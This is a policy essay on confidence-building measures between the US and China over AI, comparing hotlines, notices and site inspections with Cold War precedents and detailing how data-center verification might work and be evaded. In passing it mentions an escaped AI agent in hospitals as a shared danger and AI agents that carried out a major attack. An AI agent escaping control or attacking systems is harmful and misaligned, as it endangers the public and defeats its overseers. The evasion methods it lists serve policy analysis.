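The best example of rivals testing each other's models comes from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. They learned something about each other's blind spots without exchanging training methods. A Chinese and an American developer could technically do the same, and anyone can already test the many Chinese models whose files are public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported security weaknesses.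 The commerce secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. Chinese developers may reasonably wonder whether the results of a joint evaluation would be used the same way.

### Legal and commercial barriers

US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in the same office, the law can treat the conversation as an export to China. The rules exempt most published information, so a developer can post a test online for anyone to read, but it may still need a licence to answer detailed questions about the test in private. Weapons-related tests are harder to share. Shoker and colleagues found that many laboratories avoid these restrictions by testing their models only with uncontrolled information. In 2025 Anthropic and the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads built a filter that detects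 dangerous nuclear questions. The filter draws on expertise the agency could hardly discuss with Beijing.

Chinese researchers face legal risks too. In 2023 China broadened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, without defining them precisely. An engineer who told American visitors about a failure at a Chinese laboratory could not be sure that doing so was legal. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Nuclear experts had faced similar restrictions after 2013, and Hecker's Stanford workshops moved almost entirely to Beijing.

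Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. If several developers agreed to delay a model, an American court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output, even if their motive was safety. China's antimonopoly law also forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict new technology. Exchanging warnings carries much less legal risk than exchanging plans. In 2014 American regulators said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Reports of AI incidents could probably follow the same model if they left out prices and release dates.

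Trade secrets are a barrier even where no regulator objects. A company can lose legal protection for a secret if it does not take reasonable steps to keep it, so its lawyers will want a confidentiality agreement before any technical meeting. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce in a rival country's courts. Contracts are another barrier. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, so a Chinese developer could not repeat OpenAI's tests without special permission.

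These rules make researchers with foreign ties vulnerable. Companies do have reason to worry about theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. But many of the best researchers at American laboratories were born in China, and they would often be the most useful people at a joint meeting because they speak both languages. After the Lee case, a Chinese American scientist might sensibly decline the invitation. Suspicion can also drive people to leave a company. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, and said this was partly because Anthropic had described China as an adversary.

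### What a company's scientists cannot know

The nuclear laboratories worked for their governments, so when CAEP's scientists described how they planned to maintain China's arsenal, they were describing the government's program. One of them told the Americans at the export workshop that "the government has to listen to us." Their candour had limits, as the test at Lop Nur during Hecker's visit shows, but they knew what they were leaving out.

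Engineers at DeepSeek or OpenAI can speak only about their own company. If the Chinese military were training a model in secret, DeepSeek's staff might not know and could honestly assure American visitors that they knew of no crash program. OpenAI's staff could say the same about the Pentagon. Contact between companies can therefore correct mistakes about the companies themselves, such as a belief that a surprising release required state help, but it reveals little about a program that neither company belongs to. Governments could add scientists from military or state laboratories to the meetings. This would make the answers more relevant but also bring back the security rules and suspicions that commercial researchers had partly escaped.

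Visitors would learn little from a refusal to answer a question, since developers also keep secrets for commercial reasons. But regular meetings might give indirect warning of a crash program, because it would need experienced people and would probably recruit them from the companies. Scientists who had met the same colleagues every few months for years would notice if several of them stopped attending and publishing at once, much as Flyorov noticed the missing papers on fission in 1942. They could also ask their other contacts about the absences, which might have other explanations. Some of the missing researchers would have started their own companies, and others might have lost permission to travel.

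## Reciprocal visits to test sites and data centers

Scientists on an exchange visit depend mostly on what their hosts tell them, but inspectors can count and measure for themselves. Soviet leaders long regarded inspection as licensed spying. In early 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert and both reflected how much doubt each government would accept. The negotiators failed to agree, so the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

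### Inspections under the Stockholm Document

The Soviet Union finally accepted inspections of its army's exercises in the Stockholm Document of 1986. Any participant that doubted another was following the rules could demand an inspection, which the other could not refuse. The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and admit the inspectors within 36. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to examine the area from the ground, the air or both. They could bring maps, cameras and binoculars, and local commanders had to brief them. Hosts could keep them out of sensitive places such as defence installations. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

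In August 1987 American officers carried out the first of these inspections, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and found nothing that contradicted the Soviet notice. The notice was easy to check because thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks in open country are hard to hide and cannot disappear in 36 hours. The inspectors did not need to look inside the tanks or know what the general staff was planning, so the Soviet army risked little by letting them in.

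### The Joint Verification Experiment

When the Reagan administration took office, the Senate had still not approved the 1974 treaty that set the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. The administration said seismic stations abroad could not measure Soviet tests well enough. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which meant 95 out of 100 measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

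A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) call this misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would register as 150 or less was below one in forty, and a country that cheated this way ran the same risk of the test registering as more than 600. Analysts could also reduce the error by combining estimates from independent kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). When each method has a factor of two, combining two methods gives a factor of about 1.6, and combining three gives about 1.5.

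The administration wanted to measure at the test site instead, with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower a cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and a faster shock wave means a bigger explosion. American officials claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3. But for a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance to the device changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so the visitors need exact details of the hole, the rock and the container. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* (Lamb, 1988) describes such techniques as more intrusive than seismic ones but usable for monitoring the treaty.

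Moscow preferred seismic measurement. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories went to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to test the methods together. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, by either method, and that the treaties would incorporate the methods that proved accurate.

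The teams measured an explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and one in Kazakhstan on September 14. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140, the size the Americans had planned, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. TASS reported that the Americans' preferred method showed them violating the limit. But both readings were consistent with a legal test, since 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. American officials had to explain to the public that a reading above the limit does not prove cheating.

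The experiment helped get the treaty ratified. Around the same time, the two governments exchanged data on past tests, which let them calibrate their seismic estimates. They then wrote new rules allowing measurements at each other's sites, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. Earlier that year, the Bush administration had stopped accusing Moscow of "likely" violations.

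van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute had been political all along. CORRTEX needs months of preparation at a known site, so it cannot find a secret test, and opponents of a complete test ban liked it for that reason. Paine worked for NRDC, which campaigned for a ban, but Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed one, described the strategy in much the same way. Visits to data centers could become a similar distraction if governments spent years perfecting measurements of declared training runs and never looked for undeclared ones.

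### Visits to Russia's biological sites

Biological facilities were much harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992) reported that Russia had admitted violating the germ-warfare ban until March of that year. In a joint statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992, Russia agreed to open its laboratories. The three governments could visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Working groups were to settle the rules for military sites.

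British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, they saw hardened bunkers and incubators for very large numbers of eggs. The plant made animal vaccines, and manufacturers grow many vaccines in eggs, but the Soviet biological weapons program had also planned to grow smallpox virus in them. The visitors could say that the plant was bigger and better protected than a vaccine business needed, but their hosts could reply that a prudent country keeps spare capacity for epidemics.

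Russian officials had the same difficulty on their return visits in early 1994. At a Pfizer plant in Vigo, Indiana, they found buildings that the US Army had put up during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs, and treated them as signs of a continuing American program. Pfizer disliked the experience, and American drug companies later lobbied against routine inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

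The process broke down over military sites, and the talks ended in the mid-1990s. Russia wanted access to American and British defence facilities on terms that the two countries would not accept, and it never let their visitors into its own military biological institutes. The strongest evidence about the Soviet program had come from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 and could explain what the equipment was for.

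Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects the prospects for arms control. In Daley's summary, those prospects depend mainly on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places a large AI cluster between them because inspectors can find it easily, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency.

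### The transparency-security trade-off

Inspections can also harm a state that is complying with an agreement. A state can remove a rival's fear of secret cheating by letting it inspect any site. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse such access because inspectors would also learn things they could use in a war or an arms race. This is their explanation for why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though doing so would save money.

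In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches. Monitoring must detect cheating often enough that cheating does not pay. It must also reveal so little else that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than attack or build up its own forces. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, cheating does not pay if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can provide for complying, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

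Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping an AI agreement is worth 3 to a state and that succeeding at a secret effort to break it is worth 10. Making the effort lowers the state's payoff by 0.4. If the effort fails, the state still gets the 3 unless monitors detect the effort, in which case it gets nothing. If the effort has a 20% chance of success, monitors must be able to detect it 42% of the time to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance of success is 30%, they must detect it 81% of the time. A state that could safely allow only enough access for 60% detection would accept the first requirement and refuse the second. By raising the chance that a secret effort succeeds, faster AI research could therefore make an agreement impossible even if nobody became less trusting.

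In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The places they most needed to see included his palaces and the offices of the service that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

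The model also fits the 1920s and 1930s. Britain, the United States and other powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Limits on these forces would have required inspections, and British leaders feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies their military had.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept them at their own sites. The 1987 treaty protected key military installations from such inspections. American inspectors watched the gates of a single missile factory in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without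 revealing the design of permitted ones.

This evidence supports the theory but does not prove it. Saddam had another reason to resist, because American officials had suggested that sanctions would continue as long as he ruled, whether or not he cooperated. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that arming. They also studied limits on weapons, whereas a confidence-building visit sets no limit. Governments may therefore accept less certainty from a visit, but the host exposes just as much by letting inspectors in.

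### A visit to a data center

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of detecting violations by the cooperation they need:

| Cooperation needed | Methods | How a state might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites, secrecy rules, domestic chips, shell companies |
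| Permission to enter | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Hidden hardware, altered logs, work at an unregistered organisation |
| Agreed chip designs | Chips that report their location or forbidden uses | Modified chips, false locations |

Wasil and colleagues expect every method to miss some violations and recommend combining them. A visit to a data center could combine several checks.

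Suppose a developer has declared a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 60 days on about 145,000 chips, and a rival government sends a team to the data center during the run. The building holds 200,000 chips in 25,000 servers.

The team first walks the aisles, counts the servers and opens 150 of them at random. If the operator had put faster chips in 2% of the servers, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The count shows how much computation the site can perform. Here the declared run leaves 55,000 chips free, so the team also has reason to ask how they are being used. At 40% utilisation they could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 60 days, enough for a second run that would cross a notification threshold of 10^26.

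Inspectors could count chips today with very little equipment. Doing so would mainly expose the chips' serial numbers, which American inspectors in a Chinese data center could use to trace smuggled Nvidia chips to the dealers who sold them. But if inspectors recorded no numbers, the operator could move the same servers to the next site before the next visit, to be counted again. Instead of recording serial numbers, inspectors could attach their own numbered seals that show tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material.

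Next the team checks the power supply and the cables between servers. Chips that train one model together usually need fast links across the whole cluster, while chips that run finished models for customers mostly need fast links to a few nearby chips. The cabling therefore suggests how large a training run the building could host, and the power meters show how hard the chips are working, but neither shows what the chips are computing. Newer training methods need less communication between groups of chips, so slow links no longer reliably rule out a large run.

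Inspectors can read meters and trace cables today, but the host can rearrange the cables after the inspectors leave. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests adding power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and report remotely. A host that fears sabotage may worry most about this part of the visit, because inspectors would see the main switches and power feeds.

The team then compares the declaration with the operator's software logs, which record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. The totals should match the declared run, but a match alone shows only that the paperwork is consistent, since an operator can invent a log. Inventing one after the fact is harder if the operator sends the rival a short digital fingerprint of the log every hour. The fingerprint does not reveal the log's contents, but changing the log later would produce a different fingerprint. A developer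 could still record false entries at the time, but it would have to do so before it knew what the inspectors would ask.

The software for such fingerprints exists, and the UN board suggests starting with audit trails of this kind. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably also need logs made by the chips themselves to detect a forbidden run, which would require new rules for chipmakers. Logs can expose customers' names and a developer's failed experiments. Daley adds that outage records could show a rival how reliable a country's computing is.

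Finally, the team asks to rerun part of the computation. Suppose the developer has saved a copy of the model every hour and sent its fingerprint to the rival, and the run has 1,440 hourly segments. After the run ends, the inspectors choose 60 segments at random. For each one, engineers load the model saved at the start, feed in the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next saved model. If the developer had lied about 5% of the segments, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 60 matched.

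Rerunning 60 hours of work would occupy the whole cluster for two and a half days. A trusted cluster one-hundredth the size would need 250 days. The results also may not match exactly. Computers round decimal numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, and these differences can grow during training. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows the work, or inspectors can accept small differences, which could let some cheating go undetected.

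A successful rerun would be good evidence that the declared work produced the declared model, but it would not show what the other 55,000 chips were doing. It would also expose the developer's most valuable secrets, including the training data, the code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, could let the inspectors' program examine these files and release only a verdict. The UN board doubts that this would be secure against every state. Daley reports that researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole system under attack by a government. Developers can rerun parts of their own work today, but rivals do not yet have a safe way to do it together.

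Special hardware might eventually provide a usable mechanism. The UN board found that experts' views ranged from thinking one could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars to thinking it was impossible.

### Tours, inspections and continuous monitoring

| | Ceremonial tour | Managed inspection | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what visitors see | The host | The visitors, within agreed limits | Both sides, in advance |
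| How long it lasts | Hours | Days | Months or years |
| How easily the host could hide a run | Very easily | With some trouble, if notice is short | With difficulty at that site |
| What the host exposes | Very little | Equipment and selected records | Patterns of use over time |
| Precedent | The 1978 tour of Los Alamos | Stockholm inspections | Monitors at missile factory gates |

A rival would learn almost nothing about a crash program from a ceremonial tour, because the host could show visitors a different building. The tour might still be useful if engineers met people they could call later.

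Managed inspections let the host cover screens or close rooms, provided it answers the visitors' question some other way. Governments also have to decide when inspectors may come. Wasil and colleagues mention challenge inspections, which the chemical weapons treaty allows at short notice when one state suspects another of a violation. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because a request is a public accusation. New START let the United States and Russia each make 18 inspections a year. A small annual quota like this would suit data centers better than challenge inspections, because neither side would have to accuse the other to use it.

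Continuous monitoring goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a coalition to locate AI chips and monitor how their owners use them. Monitors would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaking sensitive information because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that only wants warning of a rival's progress would have much less reason to take that risk.

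### Neutral inspectors and embedded evaluators

A neutral inspector could examine everything and report only whether the declaration was true. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to report cheating and keep secrets. The United Nations formally ran the inspections in Iraq, but that did not keep the CIA out. Few people understand frontier training, and many of them have worked for American or Chinese developers. The UN board suggests neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together. These could hold the computers for reruns, but each side would have to send its secrets there.

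Some outsiders may soon have regular access to American developers. In an essay dated September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can notice things that visitors would miss, such as a cluster that no longer appears in the schedule. After an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, they might also confirm the company's account before the government sent it to Beijing.

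Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on American evaluators, particularly if the company paid the evaluators and could ask them to leave. The officials might trust a joint team or evaluators from a third country more, but Washington would then worry about espionage. Evaluators would also know no more about a military program elsewhere than the company's own engineers do. The pledges are voluntary and cover only two companies, and no Chinese developer has made an equivalent promise that would give Washington something in return.

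### How data centers differ from test sites

A nuclear test happens once and sends shock waves to instruments in other countries, whereas a developer can pause a training run when inspectors ask to visit and resume it somewhere else. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and resuming training requires 16 bytes for each. The saved files would take up 16 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 21 minutes, well within the 36 hours allowed under the Stockholm rules. The host would still need a second site with enough free chips, so inspectors would have to count chips across the country, not only in the building they visited.

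The operator could also leave the chips in place but use them to answer customers' questions during the visit, then return them to training when it ended. Power and network monitors left on site could record a sudden change, but the operator might blame it on a fault or a busy day.

Visitors could do more harm in a data center than at a military exercise like the one near Minsk, because they could copy a model's weights and carry them out. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. An inspector could also plant a device that let his government steal or damage models later. Hosts would therefore search visitors and keep their electronics away from the machines, which would make it harder for the visitors to trust their measurements.

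Visits to data centers could also expose customers' data. A hospital or bank that rents computing power has not agreed to let a foreign government examine its records, and the law may forbid such access. Operators could separate customers' machines from those used for training, but they could then hide a crash program on the machines set aside for customers.

Governments could begin by allowing visits to data centers that have no military or intelligence tenants. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly concentrated on civilian plants, partly because inspections of military bases could have helped the United States choose targets. Visits to these data centers might correct false suspicions about a particular company, but officials who feared a secret military project would want to see the excluded buildings.

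A joint experiment would avoid much of this difficulty. Each side could train a harmless model on public data, in a data center that served no customers, while the other tried to estimate the size of the run from meters, logs and reruns. They would then compare the estimates with the true figure, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the nuclear explosions in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Daley recommends joint tests before negotiators commit to positions. He notes that seismologists and other experts spent two decades developing methods for a nuclear test ban, and warns that AI is changing too fast to take that long again.

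## What the cases have in common and which measures are feasible

Hotlines reveal the least about a rival and site visits the most. The table compares all six kinds of measure in roughly that order.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who must act | How a state can evade it | What happened in political crises | What exists for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and risk centers | What a government chooses to say | Duty officers; for AI, a company first | Silence or a false message | Moscow and Washington kept theirs open; Beijing let calls go unanswered | A US-China incident channel, agreed but with no announced opening date |
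| Advance notice | Date, size and stated purpose | General staffs; for AI, developers | Splitting or relabelling the activity | Launch notices continued; Russia gave Ukraine no proper answer in 2022 | Reports to some domestic regulators, none between rivals |
| Rules for encounters | How crews behave | Navies; for AI, developers' test staff | Using vessels or agents the rules do not cover | US-Soviet reviews continued; Beijing cancelled meetings in 2022 | Proposals only |
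| Observation from above | Sites, construction, rough power | The host, for flights; nobody, for satellites | Dispersal and ordinary buildings | Washington and Moscow left Open Skies | Commercial pictures and public databases |
| Laboratory contacts | People, methods, some plans | Scientists and whoever employs them | Leaving things out, or sending people who do not know | US-China weapons exchanges ended in 1999 | Track II talks, with some company staff |
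| Site visits | Equipment and records | Operators and governments | Moving the work elsewhere | Visits to Russian biological sites broke down | No US-China visits; two American companies have promised to admit evaluators |

Rivals have mostly kept the confidence-building measures that gave them the least information about each other. The measures that would best reassure a frightened government are also the most likely to collapse, which is a problem for any plan to start with a hotline and work up to inspections.

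A measure that reveals little can still break down, though. The US-China naval talks expose almost nothing, yet China has cancelled meetings. Cancelling lets a country protest at little loss to itself when the other side wants the meeting more. The Soviet navy had its own reasons to keep its annual reviews with the Americans, and India and Pakistan both want their nuclear plants protected from attack. A measure seems to last when both sides would lose something by ending it.

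Most evasion exploited gaps in definitions. Armies split exercises under separate commanders, and cargo ships did things that the agreements barred only warships from doing. An AI agreement would have many more such gaps, since a developer can divide a training run, move it overnight or do much of the work with a finished model.

### Do these measures improve relations or follow them?

Some scholars think agreements between rivals get credit for improvements that preceded them. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals can achieve arms control only once they no longer need it. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states tend to sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a good compliance record is weak evidence of what an agreement changed. That year Marie-France Desjardins warned that supporters of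 confidence-building measures were overselling them.

James Macintosh, a Canadian specialist, was more hopeful. He argued that negotiating and running such measures can change how officials think about a rival, provided some officials are already tired of the old policy. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) describes how this might work. A concession reassures a rival if an aggressive state would lose too much by making it. A series of such concessions can gradually build trust, as Kydd thinks Gorbachev's did. By that standard, accepting inspectors in 1986 was a much stronger signal than opening a hotline in 1963.

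The timing of the Cold War agreements supports the sceptics' view of how measures begin. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and reached most of their other agreements during the détente of the 1970s or under Gorbachev. They agreed on very few new measures in the early 1980s, when they arguably needed them most.

The sceptics are less convincing about what happens after these measures are adopted. Several continued after relations soured, so they did not only reflect good relations. But good wording is not enough either. The rules for naval encounters that the United States and China adopted in 2014 resemble those the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1972, yet the results have been very different.

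The cases support the claim that a measure already in place can correct a particular mistake while relations are bad. Johnson's 1967 message about his aircraft probably corrected one. The cases do not show that a measure made two governments friendlier. There are only a handful of them, most involve the same two nuclear powers, and nobody can count the clashes that did not happen.

China's military openly puts the political relationship first. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that the two militaries held their annual maritime meeting in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and that the Chinese navy described its purpose as carrying out the leaders' consensus. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Talks that depend on two leaders getting along may stop when they no longer do. *Trump, Xi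 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi at Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is a good reason to settle the routine details of a channel, such as its forms and staffing, while both leaders are still in power.

### Companies, hidden capability and short leads

In most of the Cold War cases, the people who sent the notices, steered the ships or let visitors in worked for the state. With AI, a company usually has to act first, and Washington has few ways to make it do so. According to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but a company can decline. The American government may therefore be unable to tell Beijing about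 a powerful new model because it doesn't know about the model itself.

Companies also have an interest in how governments see the race. An American developer that wants lighter regulation or more electricity may say that China is close behind, and a Chinese developer that wants subsidies may say that it is about to catch up. Analysts in the other country then have to judge whether the claim reflects real progress or is lobbying. But commercial engineers change jobs, give talks and complain in public far more than weapons designers do, which makes secrets harder to keep.

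In AI, activity is also a poor guide to capability, whereas observers could judge roughly how dangerous an army of 13,000 troops was by looking at it. Notices, pictures and visits mostly correct mistakes about activity, but rivals worry about what the finished model can do, which also depends on methods and data. A government could know the exact number of chips in every Chinese data center and still be surprised by a release like Moonshot's.

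The value that leaders place on a short lead may matter most. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his preferred abbreviation for AI). If he means it, a rival's lead of a few months is a disaster, and a government may act on quite weak suspicions.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose sabotaging a rival's program does the attacker 10 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade, whether or not the rival is really running a crash program, and stops a real crash program half the time. If losing the race would do 50 units of harm, the attacker gains on average only when the chance of a crash program is above 40%, since 0.5 × 50 × 0.4 = 10. If leaders think losing would do 200 units of harm, they expect to gain from sabotage at any chance above 10%.

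The imaginary government's estimate starts at 20% and falls to 14% after a notice of a training run, or to 3% after a clean site visit. If the harm from losing is set at 50, the government holds back even without a notice. If it is set at 200, the government would attack at either 20% or 14%, and only the visit would stop it. So less demanding measures such as notices are nearly useless when a government believes that a short lead decides everything. Visits also become harder to get, because a leader who believes this will not want to show a rival anything.

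American policy does not yet reflect Trump's remark. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If Chan is right, a run of impressive Chinese models could make Washington less willing to talk just as misreading signals became more dangerous.

### When the suspicion is correct

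In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured American officials that the Soviet Union was not putting offensive missiles in Cuba. He believed this because Moscow had not told him about the missiles. His assurance did limited harm because American aircraft photographed the missile sites in October. A photograph of a data center would not correct a false assurance from a sincere but misinformed AI engineer in the same way.

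If a rival really is running a crash program, it can refuse to take part in a confidence-building measure or take part dishonestly. Dishonest participation is worse than refusal because it may let the program continue for several months without raising suspicion. Governments should therefore keep watching with their own satellites and spies even if the notices look good, and decide in advance what they will do if a rival doesn't answer a question.

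Even if the worst suspicion turns out to be true, the two sides can still use a channel to bargain. Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated by letter in 1962 over real missiles, and the crisis ended because the Soviet Union removed them and the United States could confirm this from the air. Two governments facing a real crash program would likewise need an arms control agreement that limited the program and let them check compliance. Without such an agreement, the suspicious government could only race, sabotage the program or accept the risk.

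Suspicions can also be partly correct. Bessent told CNBC after the summit that the United States "must stay ahead". A Chinese official who concludes that Washington wants a lasting advantage is right, but he might still be wrong to think that a particular company is carrying out a government plan. A notice or a visit could correct that kind of mistake.

### The cheating objection

The strongest American opposition comes from people who think Beijing would exploit any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts and regulators would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They say China gains from anything that slows the leader because it is behind in models and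 chips. In their view, inspectors could not catch the cheating because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. They also argue that an unscrupulous state learns more from an agreement than an honest one does.

The paper compares this with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War, citing Gray. According to a note in the paper, the AI model Claude wrote most of the part that contains the passage on inspection. The paper's alternative is to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, and to go as fast as possible.

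Dodge and Hochberg are writing about agreements that restrict AI, which an incident channel does not do. If Beijing hid an accident, the United States would be no worse off than without a channel, unless officials took its silence as proof that nothing had happened.

Their objection is more serious for notices, site lists and visits, because one side could answer honestly while the other lied. But American data centers are so well documented that Washington would learn more than Beijing from an honest exchange. The argument about unequal openness therefore depends on the argument about cheating. Satellite images could fairly easily reveal a large undeclared data center, but not a false statement about who uses it.

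Their alternative also has a drawback they do not discuss. From the outside, a country that cuts off its rival's chips and develops AI as fast as it can looks very much like one running a crash program.

Supporters of narrow cooperation reply that rivals can share a danger without trusting each other. Neither government wants an escaped AI agent in its hospitals or a terrorist with a new pathogen, and each benefits if the other prevents them. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither side wants third parties to gain such capabilities, whereas Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes cyber talks delicate. The American government has expertise in this subject, because its nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but most of it is too secret to share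 with Beijing.

The reply works where neither side gains from the other's failure. It is much weaker for state hacking and military AI, where one side may gain when the other fails.

### Chinese suspicions and the November chip rule

Chinese officials have their own reasons to suspect a trap. Figures on training runs could help American officials find smuggled chips, and shared safety rules could slow China down while it is behind. If China admitted an accident, American officials could also use it against China in speeches. OpenAI's own agents carried out the best-known attack of the year, but Bessent told CNBC, according to Frudd, that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. His remark gave Chinese officials some grounds for that last fear.

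On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. According to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule covers data centers outside the United States that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit on rented power at the equivalent of roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

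That is a very low limit. If each chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 330 of them would need almost ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A limit that low affects many companies that could not build a frontier model, so Chinese officials can reasonably read it as aimed at their whole industry. American officials can reply that a higher limit would let a developer avoid the rule by renting a little computing power from each of many data centers.

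Beijing's first response was angry but limited. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion that went against the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. But Xi met Trump on schedule, and both spoke warmly.

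Their governments described the results rather differently:

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A human in any military decision that uses AI | AI always under human control, with no mention of weapons |
| Safeguards | "Joint guardrails" and "reasonable regulations" | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Competition | The United States must stay ahead | Washington should remove new sources of friction |

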